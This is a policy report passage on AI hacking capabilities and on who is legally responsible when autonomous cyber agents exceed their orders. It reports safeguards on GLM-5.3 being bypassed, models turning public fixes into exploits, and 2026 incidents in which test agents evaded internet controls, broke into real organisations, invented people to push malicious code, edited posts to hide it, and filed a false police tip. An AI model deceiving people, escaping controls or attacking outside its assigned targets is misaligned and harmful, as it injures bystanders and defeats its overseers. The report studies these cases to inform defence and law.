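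### GLM-5.3 and the trimmed Kimi model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and considered the model so good at hacking that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Security partners received access first, as in Glasswing. The delay achieved little, because Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in this result, but the government tests of earlier open models are consistent with it. The researchers concluded that models able to build complete exploits on their own, as Mythos Preview could, were now publicly available. Anthropic had decided to restrict Mythos Preview less than five months earlier.

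Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks. An earlier estimate by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, was 5.7 months. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The estimates use different tasks, so the change from four to seven months in July to six or seven in October does not show that the gap has widened again, but all of them put it well under a year.

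Moonshot tried to release a strong model without its full hacking ability. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October, it removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested versions trained with and without that material on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The unfiltered version exploited 90.5% of the flaws within three attempts, and the filtered version exploited 81.0%. Filtering thus doubled the share of flaws the model failed to exploit, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker using the filtered version would still be able to exploit about four in five of them.

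The experiment is useful because few developers publish such a comparison. It suggests that hacking skill depends heavily on general programming skill. A determined user could also train the missing material back into the model. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that go beyond what the best models can already do.

China's government may set stricter limits. In October it proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and to restrict exports of AI tools that discover vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Because Chinese companies make the best open models, the rules could slow the spread of such models more than any American measure has, if the final version treats publishing weights as an export. A general model such as GLM-5.3 would probably fall outside the rules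 if they cover only specialised products, for the same reason that the Wassenaar definition failed.

### Why a patch cannot disarm a model

EternalBlue relied on a single flaw, so Microsoft's patch worked against every copy of the exploit, and the stolen tool lost value as more computers were patched. But when maintainers fix a flaw that an AI model has found, the user can ask the model to look for another. The developer also cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, which is why the AI Security Institute calls the risk "persistent and irreversible".

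A released model becomes less useful to attackers over time, because it finds less to exploit as defenders use better models to repair their software. Defenders can also download the released model. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July. By contrast, EternalBlue, which the Shadow Brokers released in 2017, could not help anyone find the next flaw in Windows. But the defensive benefits of released models go to organisations with the staff to find and fix flaws. The hospitals that had not installed a free patch after 59 days would be among the last to benefit.

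### The lag and the time it takes to patch

A lag of four to seven months, or about 120 to 210 days, is at least twice as long as the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry. But Verizon's 2024 review of data breaches found that organisations needed about 55 days after a patch was released to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and about 8% were still open after a year.

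But the lag has to be long enough for defenders to find a flaw and maintainers to fix it, as well as for organisations to install the fix. Suppose a company gives defenders a restricted model on 1 January, and an equally capable open model appears five months later, on 1 June. Defenders find a flaw on 1 February, and the maintainers release a fix on 1 April. At Verizon's rate, half the affected organisations have installed it by 26 May. The other half are still exposed when attackers get the open model, and so is everyone using software with flaws that maintainers have not yet fixed. The backlog in Anthropic's ledger suggests that many users are still waiting for such fixes.

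The estimate may overstate how quickly attackers move. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the gap between release dates differs from the time attackers take to switch models or defenders take to install protection. A criminal group with a working framework may keep using its old model for months. But the estimate is too optimistic in one respect, because attackers can use the fixes themselves.

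*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test on Firefox. The browser's maintainers publish changes to its code before they send users the finished update, and the period in between is called the patch gap. The testers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version came out. The model identified which flaws the coming fixes would close and built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

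For the most recent versions, the fixes were not enough by themselves. The model also had to find a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, repaired after the testers reported it. The testers spent over $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including a realistic test environment, and a similar sum on Chrome without success. A first-time attacker therefore could not expect to break into a browser for $1,000, but one who already has the set-up could do so again with each new release.

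In 2017 Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits a month before the exploit was published. To use the flaw during that month, an attacker had to study the patch and write an exploit, which took rare skill. With a model that can do this work in two days, an attacker has a much shorter wait and no longer needs anyone to leak a government's tools. Windows source code is not public, but Ament and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Mythos Preview reverse-engineered Microsoft's compiled updates. They have not tested whether open models can do the same.

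Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues recommend going further by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and by not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Because browsers update themselves, this advice could eliminate most of the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. A hospital that has to test each update against its scanners cannot install fixes that quickly, and attackers can now start working on an exploit the day the fix appears.

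## Who answers for an agent that exceeds its orders

A company or government can keep others from obtaining its hacking agent and still lose control of what the agent does. Cyber diplomats have hardly discussed this. The UN norms cover what states "conduct", "knowingly support" or "knowingly allow". This wording rests on the assumption that somebody chose the attack or at least knew about it, which was reasonable when people typed the commands.

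Diplomats discussed autonomy in talks about weapons such as drones, but *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an Australian Army research paper, notes that the UN's cyber groups largely ignored the subject. The paper adds that American policy on autonomous weapons expressly excludes autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

### Stuxnet outside Natanz

The nearest precedent is Stuxnet. The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the developers could not steer the malware once it was inside and had to write all its functions in advance. It had to spread by itself, mainly through USB sticks and local networks, and it later spread beyond Iran as a result. The security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran. The oil company Chevron found a copy on its network in 2010.

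Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz but did no comparable damage elsewhere. It was built to act only where it found at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, from two specific manufacturers and running within a narrow range of speeds. It also infected Chevron's office computers, which had no such converters. Bystanders had to clean their machines, but no government publicly accepted responsibility or paid them.

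Stuxnet reached places its developers had not chosen, but it could do only one thing there, so an engineer with the code could work out in advance what it would do on any given machine. An AI agent is given a goal and chooses its own route and targets, so an engineer cannot tell from its instructions which machines it will attack.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked seven models to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst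 run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, though it judged that some cases had come close to causing it. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or specifically told them not to. A mistake in the set-up made some agents believe the task had no permitted solution, but others overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

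Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent will spare bystanders just because it can recognise, when asked, that an attack would hurt them. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

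The attack on Hugging Face also began as a test of hacking skill. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

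Hugging Face's records of the attack, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, cover 9 to 13 July, including about two and a half days when the attacker was inside its systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI agent and reported no tampering with the company's public models. The company did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

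OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions into three real organisations, the earliest in April. The agents were again looking for hidden data in a simulated network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the agent broke into the real company's systems and reached several hundred rows of its data. Anthropic found the three cases on 24 July and contacted the victims three days later. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth intrusion, from January, which Anthropic's first search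 had missed and which it found in August.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder cases, some on websites run by American government agencies. The company had asked one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up sample tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in the police tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, though the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was dated 18 July. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police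 says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

| Incident | Time until discovery | Who discovered it | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July test | Three days | The testers | None; the maintainer refused the code |
| Hugging Face | A few days at most | The victim | Code run on 41 servers; credentials and internal data exposed |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | Up to about seven months | The developer | Credentials taken; several hundred rows of data exposed |
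| Philadelphia tip | Up to 81 days | The developer | A false tip, which went to spam |

People watching their own systems made the two quickest discoveries. Anthropic found its intrusions by reading old records, and might have found them even later if OpenAI had kept quiet.

### When a state is responsible

Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The standard statement of these rules is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles attribute to a state the acts of its agencies and armed forces, of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

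A state can be responsible for what its staff do even when they disobey orders. In 1880 a Mexican mayor sent soldiers to protect three Americans from a mob, and the soldiers joined the attack. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1926, even though the soldiers had acted against their instructions. A government whose AI agent ignores its limits has a weaker defense than Mexico had, because software has no legal standing of its own and the officer who launched it acted for the state.

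This applies to the July test because AISI is part of a British government department, so the agents' actions were arguably Britain's, whoever built the models. Those actions probably didn't breach any obligation, since the attempts failed and AISI contacted the people affected.

Contractors are a harder case. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives a private group lawful instructions is not usually responsible if the group carries them out unlawfully. If an American firm used an agent against a foreign fraud gang under the August 2026 memorandum, and the agent disabled a clinic, the United States could argue that the firm went beyond its instructions. The victim could reply that officials approved and supervised the operation, and that the firm was exercising governmental authority. If it was, the United States would be responsible even though the firm exceeded its orders.

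### What due diligence adds

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own products, so their agents' intrusions were not acts of the United States. A foreign victim would have to rely on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its territory.

The leading case is Corfu Channel. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. A victim that can trace an attack only to a country may therefore have a claim without showing who was behind it.

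Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them online. France and the Netherlands say it does, while Britain and Israel doubt that a specific binding rule exists. Norm (c), the voluntary version, refers to "internationally wrongful acts", and a company's accident may not be one. But the experts' 2021 explanation of the norm includes private actors, which supports a broader reading.

If the duty applies, a government that learns of a runaway agent should at least make the company stop it, preserve the records and warn the victim. Before then the duty is much weaker, because the government does not have to monitor every network. This could give governments a reason not to look for runaway agents. But the court inferred Albania's knowledge from its close watch over the channel, and a government that tests advanced models before release would struggle to claim it had no idea what they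 might do.

### An effect nobody foresaw

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* argues that an autonomous system remains a tool of the people who use it. On this view, autonomy is control that people exercise in advance by choosing the goal the software pursues, and the legality of the operation generally depends on its effects. The paper considers automatic counterattacks a harder case because the software would have to make complex legal and factual judgements. For other offensive operations, it assumes that people generally know the foreseeable effects beforehand.

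That assumption fits Stuxnet much better than it fits the AISI test, whose testers wrote that they had not anticipated how far the agents would go. Suppose an intelligence service orders an agent to copy documents from a foreign ministry. The agent enters through a firm that maintains computers for both the ministry and a hospital. It deletes some records to hide its route, which stops the hospital's system for dispensing medicines. Nobody at the service knew that the hospital was connected.

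The act is still the state's because its service launched the agent, but it is less clear that the act was unlawful. The ban on intervention requires coercion, and an accident is hardly coercion. Norm (f) contains the disputed word "intentionally". A claim based on sovereignty is stronger because it can rest on the damage alone, but Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule.

The state could not easily plead force majeure, the legal excuse for events beyond a state's control, because the excuse is unavailable to a state that took on the risk. This state did so by releasing an agent to choose its own route through foreign networks. The service may not have foreseen damage to that hospital, but since the incidents of 2026 no government can credibly claim not to have known that agents might leave their assigned targets.

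The argument is weaker when the law applies to a person instead of a state. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) examines when civilians who hack in a war lose their protection from attack. One test is whether a person causes harm in a single step. Someone who plants a mine meets this test, because they decided in advance what the mine would do. Someone who gives a group of agents a broad goal and leaves them to pursue it may not, because the agents make the decisive choices later. The law would then treat that person like a weapons manufacturer, who does not lose protection.

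Saito and colleagues want technical records to show how specific an agent's goal was at launch. These records would also be useful after an accident, as long as vague orders did not reduce anyone's responsibility. Otherwise operators would have a reason to write vague orders.

There may be no one to prosecute either, since hacking offences usually require a person who meant to break in. A victim of a company's agent would probably have to sue for negligence, possibly in a foreign court and against several firms that blame one another. Anthropic said it was handling the repairs after its intrusions as if it alone were responsible, but nothing obliges another company to do the same.

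### A hospital in another country

Suppose a company in country A tests an agent on a simulated hospital that has the same name as a real hospital in country B. The agent cannot reach the simulation, so it finds the real hospital online and shuts down its patient records, and ambulances have to go elsewhere.

B's investigators see stolen passwords being used and rapid commands arriving from rented servers in A. Nobody has asked for money, which makes a criminal gang less likely and sabotage more likely. The evidence that this was a test, including the agent's instructions, is on the company's computers in A. B may be able to tell that the attacker is an AI agent, as Hugging Face did, without learning whose it is. B also has to consider that other hospitals may be next. If relations with A are already bad, B's ministers will probably suspect an attack.

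In a hypothetical case, B's analysts think that, of 100 incidents that look like this, 60 would be attacks by A's government, 30 would be crimes and 10 would be accidents. A would admit to eight of the ten accidents, but it might also falsely claim that some of its attacks were accidents. The more often it would do that, the less a message from A claiming an accident should change B's estimate.

| Share of attacks that A would call accidents | False claims | True claims | Chance that a claimed accident is real |
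|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 8 | 87% |
| 10% | 6 | 8 | 57% |
| 50% | 30 | 8 | 21% |

Without a message, B would put the chance of an accident at 10%. Even a fairly unreliable message should therefore make B hesitate before retaliating. B will find the message more convincing if it arrives before B has complained, because an attacker hoping to stay hidden would not volunteer it. It should include the time the agent entered, the accounts it used and the machines it changed, so that B can check them against its own records. Just Security proposes detailed, tamper-proof logs for agents that American firms use in government operations, and these logs would also make the message easier to believe.

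Prompt notice also helps the hospital directly, because the company can stop the agent at its source and tell the hospital which passwords to change. But somebody has to discover the accident before a warning can go out, even through a channel like the one the United States and China have agreed on. With live monitoring, the company might warn B before the morning shift, whereas the victims of Anthropic's intrusions would have waited months.

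### Common interest and convenient excuse

Accidents have led rivals to make agreements before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. That September, states adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border.

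These precedents support a duty to warn more than they support limits on hacking. Neither agreement removed any weapons, and the 1986 convention lets each state choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States might similarly agree to report accidents in companies' tests but disclose nothing about their own military agents.

The opposite inference is that every attacker now has an excuse. A government that blamed a blackout on a test that got out of control would have sounded absurd before 2026, but it can now point to real cases.

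But the excuse is riskier for a government than the usual response, which is to deny everything. Russia and China have denied involvement in operations attributed to them, and denial commits them to nothing. A government that says its agent escaped has admitted whose agent it was, which is often the hardest thing for a victim to prove. It can then expect demands to stop the agent, hand over the records and pay for the damage. Blaming a private company is less risky, since the company's conduct is not the state's, but the government would still have to produce a company that could plausibly have been running such a test and whose records match the victim's.

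The excuse also becomes less believable with repetition, because real accidents should affect friends and strangers as well as rivals. OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI, and Anthropic's model sent its false tip to an American police department. If one country's agents kept causing incidents in its enemies' power grids, few governments would believe they were accidents.

Accidents therefore probably help agreement more than they hinder it, as long as states treat retaliation and repair separately. A credible claim of accident should make the victim less willing to retaliate but not reduce what the source owes for the damage. An attacker who falsely claimed an accident would then have to pay for the damage, while an honest government would still have a good reason to call the victim early.
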